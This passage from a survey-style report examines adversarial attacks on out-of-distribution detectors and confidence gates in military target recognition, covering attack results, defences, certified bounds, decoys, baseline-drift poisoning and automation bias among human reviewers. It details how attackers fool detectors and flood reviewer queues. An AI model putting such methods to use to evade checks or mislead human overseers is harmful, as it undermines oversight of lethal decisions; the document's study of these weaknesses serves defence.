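| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, comparing images with class names | 0.95 | below 0.10 |

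Individual examples show that the attack also works in the other direction. A change too small to notice raised the Mahalanobis score of a familiar photo of a crab from about 1,000, typical of familiar images, to about 2,800, typical of unfamiliar ones.

Averaging two detectors helped somewhat. In a slightly different set-up, two networks using the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.56 and 0.55 under attack, and 0.69 when averaged. Image size mattered more. Fort had enlarged the photos from 32 × 32 to 384 × 384 pixels before attacking them, which gave the attacker 144 times as many pixels to change. When he attacked the small originals instead, the Mahalanobis distance still scored 0.93. This fits the earlier rule that many small changes add up, and suggests that results on tiny images may overstate how well a detector would work with high-resolution cameras.

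*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) then tested ordinary detectors and earlier defences with a larger budget of 8/255, which it argues still leaves the meaning of an image unchanged. Its end-to-end attack follows the whole calculation from the pixels to the detector's final score. The table gives the AUROC for some of the detectors tested, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and results averaged over eight unfamiliar ones.

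| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, softmax share | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| OpenGAN, trained to tell real from generated features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| ALOE, softmax share | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
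| ATD, the team's own defence | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

When the attack altered both collections, every detector except ATD scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Several defences stayed above 0.5 when the attack altered only one collection. The relevant result depends on what the opponent controls. An opponent who wants to get an unfamiliar object past the detector only needs to alter that object, but an army that owns both the real tanks and the decoys can alter both.

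Some earlier defences had looked strong because their developers attacked only the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested a defence called OSAD and found that its detector had an AUROC of 0.81 when they attacked only the classifier, but 0.54 when they attacked the detector itself.

### Why the detector fails along with the classifier

A detector's output, like the confidence score, is calculated from the image, usually by the same network. An attacker who can work out how each pixel affects the confidence score can do the same for the detector's output.

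Suppose an attacker finds a change to the cow photo that raises its "tank" output from −2 to 8. The softmax score is now almost exactly 1 and the energy is −8, the same as for a real tank. This change passes both checks because both use the same raw outputs, so passing the second check can take little extra work.

The Mahalanobis distance uses features instead, so the attacker may have to satisfy two aims at once. They can look for the change δ that minimises

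loss for the wanted answer + *λ* × unfamiliarity score, with ‖δ‖ ≤ *ε*

where *λ* sets how much weight the detector gets. Adding a third or fourth detector adds more terms to this sum. It makes the search harder, but the attacker can use the same method.

Attackers often don't need to target the detector. Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 photos to fool only the classifier, then ran nine detectors on them. The detectors were set to flag 5% of ordinary photos, and they flagged between 4% and 13% of the altered ones. Chen and colleagues consider this correct behaviour, since a slightly altered photo of a dog is still a photo of a dog. But a detector of unfamiliar inputs therefore gives little protection against an over-confidence attack on a familiar object.

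TriScore combines an energy score with two other signals from the same network. One measures how close an image is to changing class, and the other measures how much the answer changes when the image is flipped or cropped. Its average AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.72 on the four networks when images were altered to fool only the classifier, by up to 4/255 per pixel in most attacks. Those were the best results on each network, but they are a weak basis for automatic action. Gursoy and Mansard also report that TriScore is not robust against an attacker who targets the detector itself, and that images altered to evade it often evaded several simpler detectors too.

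*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector built specifically to catch altered images by looking for unusual jumps between a network's layers. When its developers attacked the classifier and detector together with a budget of 8/255, the detector alone had a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% at a setting that flagged 5% of clean images.

### Training detectors on attacked inputs

Developers can include attacked images of both kinds in the training. ALOE, the defence by Chen and colleagues, looks for parameters *θ* that minimise

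average over familiar images of [ max over δ of loss(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ] + *λ* × average over unfamiliar images of [ max over δ of loss(*f*(*x* + δ), equal scores) ]

The first part is ordinary adversarial training. The second teaches the network to give all classes equal scores on the worst-case version of each unfamiliar image. Developers can only train on the unfamiliar images they have, and an opponent can choose others. ATD tries to address this weakness with a second network that generates artificial unfamiliar features during training.

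AROS, a 2024 method by Mirzaei and Mathis, borrows from the theory of stable physical systems. It first trains a classifier on familiar images altered by attacks and fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class. It then draws features from the improbable edges of these distributions as stand-ins for unfamiliar images. Finally, it trains a component called a neural ODE, which changes the features *h* over time according to a learned rule d*h*/d*t* = *g*(*h*). This is meant to make familiar and unfamiliar features settle at different resting points, with small disturbances dying out on the way.

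In one dimension, a rule that does this is d*h*/d*t* = −(*h* − *h*\*), where *h*\* is the resting point. A disturbance then shrinks in proportion to e^(−*t*). Less than 1% of it remains after the 5 time units that AROS uses. With many features, the equivalent condition is that all eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives have negative real parts. Training rewards the network for meeting a stricter version of this condition.

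The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with both collections attacked at 8/255.

| Detector | No attack | 1,000-step attack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHM, no defence | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| ALOE | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| ATD | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| RODEO, a 2024 defence | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| AROS | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, AROS scored between 0.68 and 0.75 under attack, depending on the unfamiliar collection.

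These figures warrant caution. The stability theorem covers disturbances close to a resting point, but an attacker changes the image before the network extracts its features. A change that moves the features far enough could make them settle at the wrong resting point. The training also encourages stability but doesn't guarantee it.

Another concern is gradient masking, where a defence hides the information that an attack needs without removing the weakness. A system that damps disturbances also reduces each pixel's effect on the final score, so an attack that relies on this effect may get little information. Removing the stability terms from AROS's training cut its AUROC under attack from 0.80 to 0.18. This drop could mean that the terms make AROS more robust to the attack, or that they mainly hide gradients from it. AROS still scored 0.79 under AutoAttack, a standard suite that normally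 includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, which is some reassurance.

All these attacks targeted the detector's own score, so they were adaptive in a basic sense. But they were general-purpose tools, and Mirzaei and Mathis ran them themselves. No independent team seems to have published an attack on AROS. Earlier defences scored lower in later tests, which is a reason to wait for an independent attack. ALOE had an AUROC of 0.91 in its developers' tests at 1/255, 0.29 in the 2022 tests at 8/255, and 0.16 in the 2024 tests. ATD fell from 0.69 in its developers' tests to 0.37, partly because the later tests used a harder pair of collections.

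Even if the 0.80 figure is accurate, a gate with that score would make many mistakes. Under attack, with the threshold set so that AROS classified 95% of one kind of image correctly, it misclassified 45% of the other kind.

Later defences vary in how well they have been tested. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines adversarial training with a search for parameters where the error changes only gradually. *HALO* (2025) checks for gradient masking with attacks transferred from another model and attacks that use no gradients. Both did somewhat less damage than the attack with full knowledge of the model. This is expected of a defence that doesn't mask its gradients, because an attacker with more information should do better.

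ROSS, the detector in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026), requires no retraining. It makes 25 noisy copies of each image and takes their median score. It also gives a bonus to images whose scores vary little, since unfamiliar images tend to have less stable scores. On CIFAR-10, attacks at 8/255 that made unfamiliar images look familiar cut the softmax share's AUROC to 0.04. ROSS raised it to 0.53, and its best version reached 0.59. On CIFAR-100, every version stayed below 0.50. The attacks targeted the underlying score, not ROSS, so the results probably overstate ROSS's strength against an opponent who knows about the detector.

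Stoica and colleagues also found that a defence can work against attacks in only one direction. An earlier method, PRO, searches near each image for the version with the lowest confidence. In one test it had an AUROC of 0.56 when the attack made familiar images look unfamiliar, but 0.11 when the attack made unfamiliar images look familiar. A gate that used PRO would be weaker against the second attack, which is the one that causes automatic errors.

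### Why detecting altered images is nearly as hard as classifying them

Noticing that someone has tampered with an image may be easier than working out what it originally showed, but only to a limited extent. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the best detector can withstand changes at most twice as large as the best classifier can.

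Tramèr's theorem covers a classifier that can also reject an input. The classifier is robust at distance *ε* for an image if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within *ε*. Tramèr builds from it an ordinary classifier, which cannot reject inputs, that is robust at distance *ε*/2.

The new classifier runs the detector on the altered image and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within *ε*/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds, because the original image is within *ε*/2 and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most *ε*/2 from the altered one, which is at most *ε*/2 from the original. It is therefore within *ε* of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong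 label.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors, because two errors cannot turn one valid message into the other, but it can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The new classifier is impractical because searching all nearby images would take far too long, but it is useful for checking claims about detectors. When Tramèr wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data was right on about 79% of images under attacks of 4/255. Anyone who claimed a detector that was robust on 90% of images at 8/255 would also be claiming a classifier that was robust on 90% at 4/255, which would be a major breakthrough.

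Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a perturbation size where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another team allowed perturbations to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace the digit with a different one. Most of the 14 teams had not tried adaptive attacks, and later work broke several of the detectors.

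The theorem does not prove those claims false, because a slow classifier might do things that a fast one cannot. Tramèr doubts this, since the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by training data than by computing power. The result also works in reverse, so a better robust classifier would, in principle, give a better detector.

The theorem applies only to altered versions of familiar images, so it can't be used to test AROS's claims about unfamiliar ones. It also requires a distance measure in which two steps of *ε*/2 never add up to more than *ε*. The usual measure for an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't have this property. The theorem doesn't cover decoys, because they are new objects rather than altered images.

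### From digital images to real vehicles

Almost all of this evidence comes from digital image files, many only 32 pixels wide, and from attackers who had full access to the model. None of these studies built a physical object to fool an OOD detector. The 3D-printed turtle shows that a physical surface can carry an optimised pattern, but printed patches on a Jeep stopped working when the drone flew higher. Attackers without that access are also weaker. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ATD with images optimised against other models, its AUROC never fell below 0.86, compared with 0.69 when the images were optimised against ATD itself.

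In other ways, the laboratory tests make the opponent's task look harder than it is. A good decoy tank resembles the tanks in the training data, so a detector that works perfectly should rate it as familiar. The opponent doesn't need to optimise anything, and none of the defences in this section would help.

An enemy can also easily make a real vehicle look unfamiliar, since any unusual paint might do it. Flagging such a vehicle would be correct, but the enemy could use this to increase the analysts' workload. The detector also adds work on a normal day. If it flags 5% of familiar inputs, a gate that used to accept 700 sightings would send 35 of them to analysts.

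### Detectors that update their own baseline

The training data goes out of date as seasons change and new vehicles appear, so a fixed detector raises more and more false alarms. Letting the detector keep learning from the inputs it accepts can reduce these alarms, but it also lets an adversary condition the detector, as Germany conditioned British radar operators before its ships left Brest.

Suppose a detector stores the average value of a feature, accepts any input within 3 standard deviations of it, and moves the average 1% of the way towards each input it accepts. It would reject a new type of decoy that is 12 standard deviations from the average. But the enemy can first show it a series of objects that are each just under 3 standard deviations from the current average, in the direction of the decoy. The detector accepts each object as normal and moves the average by about 0.03 standard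 deviations. After roughly 300 objects, the average has moved by 9 standard deviations and the detector accepts the decoy.

Genuine inputs pull the average back, so the enemy has to supply a large share of the detector's inputs, around half in this example. Once the average has moved by 3, the detector starts rejecting many genuine inputs, and the rejected ones no longer correct the average. Supplying half the traffic would be difficult on a busy civilian road, but much easier near the front, where the enemy may own nearly every vehicle in view.

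One input can sometimes affect another's score even when the detector does no long-term learning. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that OpenGAN's standard test procedure leaves the network in training mode, so information leaks between images in the same batch. An opponent who supplied most of a batch might be able to change how the detector scores the rest.

The tests of AROS, ROSS and TriScore don't address this problem, because all three use a baseline that is fixed before use. Developers of a detector that updates its baseline could keep a copy of the original, measure the total drift from it, and require a person to approve large changes. The reviewer would have to decide whether the new vehicles on the road are an ordinary change or something the enemy has arranged.

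## What can be proved about a gate, and where proof stops

Several detectors in the last section looked strong until someone tried a better attack. A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Researchers have proved upper bounds on confidence scores, guarantees for sets of possible answers, and error bounds for systems that may decline to answer. All of these guarantees have drawbacks, and none of them covers a decoy that gives a sensor the same readings as a real target.

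### A ceiling on the score

A certified bound is a proved limit on how far a score can move under any change within the perturbation budget. The simplest version needs only the budget *ε* and a number *L*, the most that the score can change per unit of change in the input:

highest possible score = current score + *L* × *ε*

If *L* is 2 and the budget is 0.1, an attacker cannot raise a score of 0.55 above 0.75, so a gate with a threshold of 0.90 will still send that case to a person.

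In an ordinary network, *L* is usually far too large to be useful. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, get a smaller one by adding random noise to an image many times and averaging the scores. Two similar images produce largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much. If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the average score has

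*L* ≤ √(2/π) / *σ*

With pixel values from 0 to 1 and *σ* = 0.4, *L* is about 2, as in the example.

Noise this strong hides much of the picture, so Franco and colleagues clean up the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. The bound applies only to the averaged score, which the system must estimate by running the classifier on many copies. With 1,000 copies, if the measured average is 0.55, we can be 99.9% confident that the true average is below 0.61. Allowing for this estimation error raises the ceiling from 0.75 to 0.81.

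The budget is also smaller than it looks. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A small CIFAR photo has 3,072 values, and changing each by less than half a brightness step out of 255 uses up a budget of 0.1.

The gate also scores only the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. In the example, an image that scores 0.95 might have scored only 0.75 before the attack. To guarantee that the original would have scored at least 0.90, the threshold would have to be 1.10, which is impossible.

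### Ceilings for unfamiliar images

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) calculate a ceiling without sampling. They replace each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it, then work out the range of possible outputs for each unit, layer by layer. Suppose a unit multiplies two pixels, 0.5 and 0.3, by weights of +2 and −1 and adds the results, which gives 0.70. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.01, the highest output is 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73 and the lowest is 0.67.

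The ceiling is always valid but often too high, because the method assumes that all units can reach their extremes at once. The excess grows with each layer, so the method works best on fairly shallow networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained their network to keep the ceiling low around unfamiliar images. One example is a photo of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the network's ten classes. No change of up to 0.01 per pixel can raise the photo's score for any class to 22.7%, compared with 10% for an even split between the classes.

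An earlier method, from Meinke and Hein's *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019), compares how densely familiar and unfamiliar training images lie around an input, and moves the scores towards an even split where the unfamiliar ones dominate. Meinke and Hein proved that the scores approach an even split far from the training data, where ordinary ReLU networks become more confident. They then attacked 200 images of random noise, staying within regions where their method's confidence could not exceed 11%. For eight of nine other methods trained on CIFAR-10, the attack made at least 90% of the noise images score as more familiar than a typical real photo. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that Meinke and Hein's method gave no useful guarantee around real photos.

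Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, combined the two ideas. A small certified network estimates the probability *q* that an image is familiar, and a separate classifier scores the *K* classes. The final score for a class is

*q* × (classifier's score) + (1 − *q*) / *K*

The classifier's score can't exceed 1, so an upper limit on *q* also limits the final score. With ten classes and *q* at most 0.30, the final score is at most 0.37, even if the attacker completely controls the classifier's output. The classifier can be any network, so it loses almost no accuracy. The combined system classified 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 90% for the interval method alone.

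The table shows how well these methods separate familiar from unfamiliar images. The last column gives the minimum AUROC that the proof guarantees under any attack on the unfamiliar images within the budget.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Method | Budget per pixel | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers and CIFAR-10 photos | Intervals | 0.03 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
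| Handwritten digits and letters | Intervals | 0.3 | 0.990 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photos | Intervals | 0.01 | 0.856 | 0.423 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photos | Combined | 0.01 | 0.898 | 0.461 |
| Animals and aircraft | Combined | 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.674 |

The guarantee is strong for house numbers, which look nothing like the photos. In three of the other four rows, it is too weak to rule out a ranking worse than guessing. Real attacks in the main tests lowered the combined method's AUROC to within 1.4 percentage points of the guaranteed value, so loose arithmetic is not the main reason for that method's weak guarantees.

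A gate also needs a fixed threshold, and at a fixed threshold the combined method guarantees almost nothing. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of the animal photos, the method could not guarantee that it would reject even one aircraft photo, and the attack got every aircraft photo accepted.

Both methods train for low ceilings on confidence only around unfamiliar images, so they offer little protection if an attacker alters a photo of a truck until the classifier labels it a tank. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also point out that no certificate of this kind guarantees that right answers keep scoring higher than wrong ones, which a gate needs.

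*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) takes the opposite approach and proves that a test will detect altered images if the alteration is larger than some minimum. The test uses the network's internal features to measure how far an image lies from its nearest neighbour in the training set. It could miss a good decoy, which can differ enormously from the empty field it stands in and still lie very close to a training image of a real launcher.

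### Sets of answers that usually contain the truth

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any model, but a poor model produces large sets.

Suppose developers want the set to contain the correct class 90% of the time. They take 99 labelled images that the model did not train on and record the model's score for the correct class of each. They use the tenth-lowest of these scores, say 0.40, as a cut-off. For a new image, the set contains every class that scores at least 0.40.

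The proof only involves counting. If the new image comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of its correct class is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places are below the cut-off, so the set misses the correct class at most 10% of the time.

A gate could let the machine act alone whenever the set contains exactly one class. An image that scores 0.94 for "tank", 0.04 for "truck" and 0.02 for "car" gives a set with only "tank" in it, so the machine acts. Scores of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07 give a set with both "tank" and "truck" in it, so the case goes to a person.

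The 90% is an average over all images, including the ones the gate sends to people. In 1,000 sightings, the set may miss the truth about 100 times. If the gate accepts 700 of those sightings and all 100 misses are among them, the selective risk is 14%.

An attacker can break the basic guarantee by altering new images, because the altered images no longer come from the same population as the calibration images. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite Gendler and colleagues (2022) and Yan and colleagues (2024) for versions that keep their guarantee under perturbation. A simple way to keep it is to lower the cut-off by a certified bound on how far an attack can move any class's score. If no attack within the budget can move a score by more than 0.2, developers can lower the cut-off from 0.40 to 0.20. A correct class that scored at least 0.40 before the attack still scores at least 0.20 after it, so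 the set still contains the correct class at least 90% of the time.

The lower cut-off makes the sets larger. Scores of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 used to give "tank" alone, but now they give "tank or truck", so the case goes to a person. The guarantee also holds only for changes to the input within the certified bound's small budget. The method can't help with a wooden dummy if the only classes are "tank", "truck" and "car", because no set of those classes contains the right answer.

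Conformal methods can also limit a detector's false alarms, but this doesn't guarantee that it detects anything. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested a detector that learns from the inputs it receives and has a certified false-alarm rate. Its attack moved each unfamiliar input partway towards the most similar familiar one, as measured by the network's features.

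| Share of the distance moved | False alarms | Unfamiliar inputs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The guarantee held throughout, and false alarms became slightly rarer, but by the last row the detector missed almost everything. The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it.

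### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the perturbation budget and lets an opponent with full knowledge of the classifier choose any test inputs. But the learner may abstain, and it sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to answer.

The learner needs the batch because an opponent who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can submit it thousands of times. Each copy looks normal alone, but in the batch the copies form a suspicious cluster.

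Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

share of ordinary inputs rejected + share of test inputs answered wrongly ≤ roughly √(*d*/*n*)

Here *n* is both the number of training examples and the number of test inputs. The VC dimension *d* measures how flexible the allowed rules are. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for a cut-off on a single scale and 3 for straight lines on a flat surface.

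With *d* = 100 and a million examples, the bound is about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without an opponent, the corresponding bound is *d*/*n*, or 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this loss is unavoidable. Large neural networks are so flexible that the bound guarantees little for them.

The algorithm trains a classifier in the usual way. It then searches for another allowed rule that agrees with the classifier on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. If it finds one, it rejects the inputs where the two disagree and repeats the search until no such rule remains. The true rule is one of the allowed rules and agrees with the training labels, so if the classifier were still wrong on many of the inputs it answers, the true rule would disagree with it there and the search would not have ended.

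The theorem's limit on the share of test inputs the learner rejects depends on how much they differ from ordinary inputs. That share can exceed the rejection rate for ordinary inputs by up to the total variation distance between the two populations, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the earlier example with 100 decoys among 1,100 sightings, the distance is at most about 0.09, so the decoys add at most about 9 percentage points to the rejection rate. If an army replaced or repainted all its vehicles, the distance could be close to 1 and the learner might reject everything. That would often be right, since the training data would contain no information about the new vehicles.

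The result also assumes that one of the allowed rules is perfect. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of rejections and errors much below about 10%, the square root of 1%.

A gate on a live video feed can't wait for a whole batch of inputs before deciding. Goel and colleagues (2023) analyzed inputs that arrive one at a time, and Heinzler's *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) restates and partly corrects their analysis. In this setting, an opponent can insert an input at any time, and the learner finds out the true label after each round. The analysis counts wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions on ordinary inputs as errors, but not abstentions on inserted inputs.

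Suppose launchers are always longer than trucks, but the learner doesn't know the dividing length. It has seen trucks of up to 9 metres and launchers of 11 metres or more. It never makes a mistake, because it answers only outside this gap and abstains inside it. Each time it learns the label of a vehicle in the gap, the gap narrows. The *i*-th ordinary vehicle falls in the gap only if it is the longest truck or the shortest launcher so far, and the chance of that is at most 2/*i*. Over *T* rounds this adds up to about 2 log *T* abstentions, or 18 for 10,000 vehicles.

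But the opponent can put a vehicle in the gap in every round, which forces the learner to abstain every time. The theorem puts no penalty on those abstentions, even though each one takes up a reviewer's time.

More complicated rules also lead to errors. If the learner knows how ordinary inputs are distributed, the bounds over *T* inputs are *d*² log *T* expected errors and 6*d* unnecessary abstentions. For *d* = 10 and 10,000 inputs, these bounds are about 920 errors and 60 abstentions. If the learner does not know the distribution and *d* is 1, Heinzler gives a bound of √(*T* log *T*) for both errors and unnecessary abstentions, which is about 300 of each for 10,000 inputs.

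For rules with a single cut-off, Heinzler also extends the theory to labels that are sometimes wrong. This is harder because one wrong label could misplace the edge of the gap. In war, the learner may never get a label, as NATO found when it tried to confirm its claimed tank strikes in Kosovo.

Goldwasser and colleagues also explicitly assume that the correct label for a given input doesn't change between training and use. A perfect decoy breaks this assumption, because an image that was always correctly labeled "launcher" in the training data can now also show painted wood.

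### When a decoy and a target look the same

Suppose an enemy has 50 launchers and 150 decoys, and a drone's camera gets exactly the same readings from both. A confidence score is a function of the readings, so it is the same for both, and its AUROC for telling launchers from decoys is exactly 0.5. A larger network, more training or a better detector can't change this.

Bayes' rule gives the correct score. If *x* stands for the readings and the drone is equally likely to see any of the 200 objects, the odds that an object is real are

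(50 / 150) × (chance of *x* from a launcher / chance of *x* from a decoy)

For a perfect decoy the second fraction is 1, so the odds are 1 to 3 and the correct confidence is 25%, the share of real launchers among the 200 objects. The table compares a model trained without decoys, which might output 0.97, with one that outputs the correct 0.25. The gate's threshold is 0.90.

| | Trained without decoys | Correct confidence |
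|---|---|---|
| Score for "launcher" | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Accepted as launchers | 200 | 0 |
| Wrong among the accepted | 150 | none |
| Sent to people | 0 | 200 |

With the first model, the machine acts on 150 decoys. With the second, it makes no automatic mistakes, but only because it makes no automatic decisions about these objects, so the gate saves no work.

Very few perfect decoys are enough to make a gate that uses the correct confidence send every object to people. With 50 launchers and 5 decoys, the correct confidence that any one object is a launcher is 91%. A sixth decoy lowers it to 89%, below the gate's threshold, so all 56 objects go to people.

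A classifier can sometimes tell imperfect decoys from launchers, but it needs strong evidence. With 150 decoys, a score of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, requires readings that a launcher is 27 times as likely to produce as a decoy.

A certified bound doesn't help against a decoy, because it limits only the effect of small changes to an existing image. Putting a decoy in an empty field might change 800 pixels by 0.3 each, a distance of about 8.5 in the units of the first example, where the budget was 0.1. With *L* = 2, the formula then allows the score to rise by 17, which rules nothing out because the score can't exceed 1.

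A larger budget would not solve the problem either. Suppose a certificate guaranteed that an image of the field would score below 0.90 for "launcher" even after someone put a decoy there. A real launcher in the same place would produce the same image, so it would also score below 0.90.

Bitterwolf and colleagues encountered a mild form of this conflict. Their "unfamiliar" training images included some from the familiar classes. Forcing low ceilings around all of them also lowered the network's confidence in familiar images, and the AUROC without an attack fell from 0.93 to 0.70. They got better results by exempting the fifth of the unfamiliar images with the highest ceilings. But those are the images the network finds hardest to tell from familiar ones, and a good decoy would be among them.

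Adding "decoy" as a class creates the risk that the machine will dismiss real launchers. With 150 decoys, the best answer for every object is "decoy", with 75% confidence, so the gate still sends everything to people. With 450 decoys, the confidence is 90% and the machine can dismiss all 500 objects by itself. The system then misses every launcher, even though coverage is 100%, selective risk is 10% and the score is perfectly calibrated.

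These figures also assume that the number of decoys is known. If analysts know only that the enemy has 50 launchers and somewhere between 50 and 450 decoys, the correct confidence could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. The enemy can change the number of decoys overnight, so a score that was accurate last month may now be wrong.

Sending the case to a person helps only if that person can find out something the camera did not record, for example from another sensor.

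## What human reviewers see and how they can be overloaded

Human reviewers can correct only the cases that the confidence gate refers to them. If 100 decoys pass the gate, the reviewers never see them, so hiring more reviewers or training them better would not help.

Reviewing the queue also does little to prepare analysts to spot decoys, because they see only cases where the machine is unsure and get no practice with its confident mistakes. If developers retrain the model on the analysts' corrections, the new training data won't include the decoys either.

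An army can ensure that people see the errors the machine makes with high confidence by having them approve every case. But each case then comes with the machine's answer, often with a high confidence score.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on the system's wrong advice, as can happen when a decoy scores highly. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as can happen when the software discards a disguised truck.

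In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 135 people through a simulated drone mission. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their answers, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

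The participants were somewhat selective about following the robot. The figures imply that they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, and those who kept their answers had been more confident to begin with. The task tested memory, and participants got no feedback that could have revealed that the robot was guessing.

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) tests something closer to an attack on the confidence score. The researchers kept the AI's accuracy the same and changed only the confidence it displayed. In a second experiment, they also gave participants information to help them judge whether the scores were reliable.

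| Displayed confidence | Noticed the problem | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected right advice | Accuracy gained from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | – | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| Too high | 26% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| Too high, with a warning | 74% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |
| Too low | 29% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| Too low, with a warning | 76% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |

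Inflated confidence scores made people accept more wrong advice, and only about a quarter of them noticed that the scores were too high. Warning people about the inflation fixed most of that, but it also made them reject more correct advice, so they gained hardly anything overall. Military analysts warned about inflated scores might likewise dismiss more real targets.

### Do experts resist it?

Medicine has the most evidence on expert reviewers. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 invented breast imaging cases. Each report had a line giving the AI's estimate of the cancer risk as a percentage. Junior residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. Senior residents chose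 correctly in about 90% of cases either way.

An earlier experiment with 27 radiologists gave less reason to rely on seniority. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the experimenters made the first ten AI suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The initial correct suggestions may have strengthened the effect, much as years of accurate exercise announcements helped the Soviet Union's deception in 1968.

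Training people to evaluate AI output doesn't fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate output critically. All of them could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o on six cases, but for half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. That group's diagnostic score was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group given sound advice. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

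Some experts rely too little on AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were right kept their answer against wrong AI advice in 487 of 569 cases (86%). But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they changed their answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). An inflated confidence score would rarely mislead such reviewers, but they also benefit little from a good system.

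In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to classify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. The cadets then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

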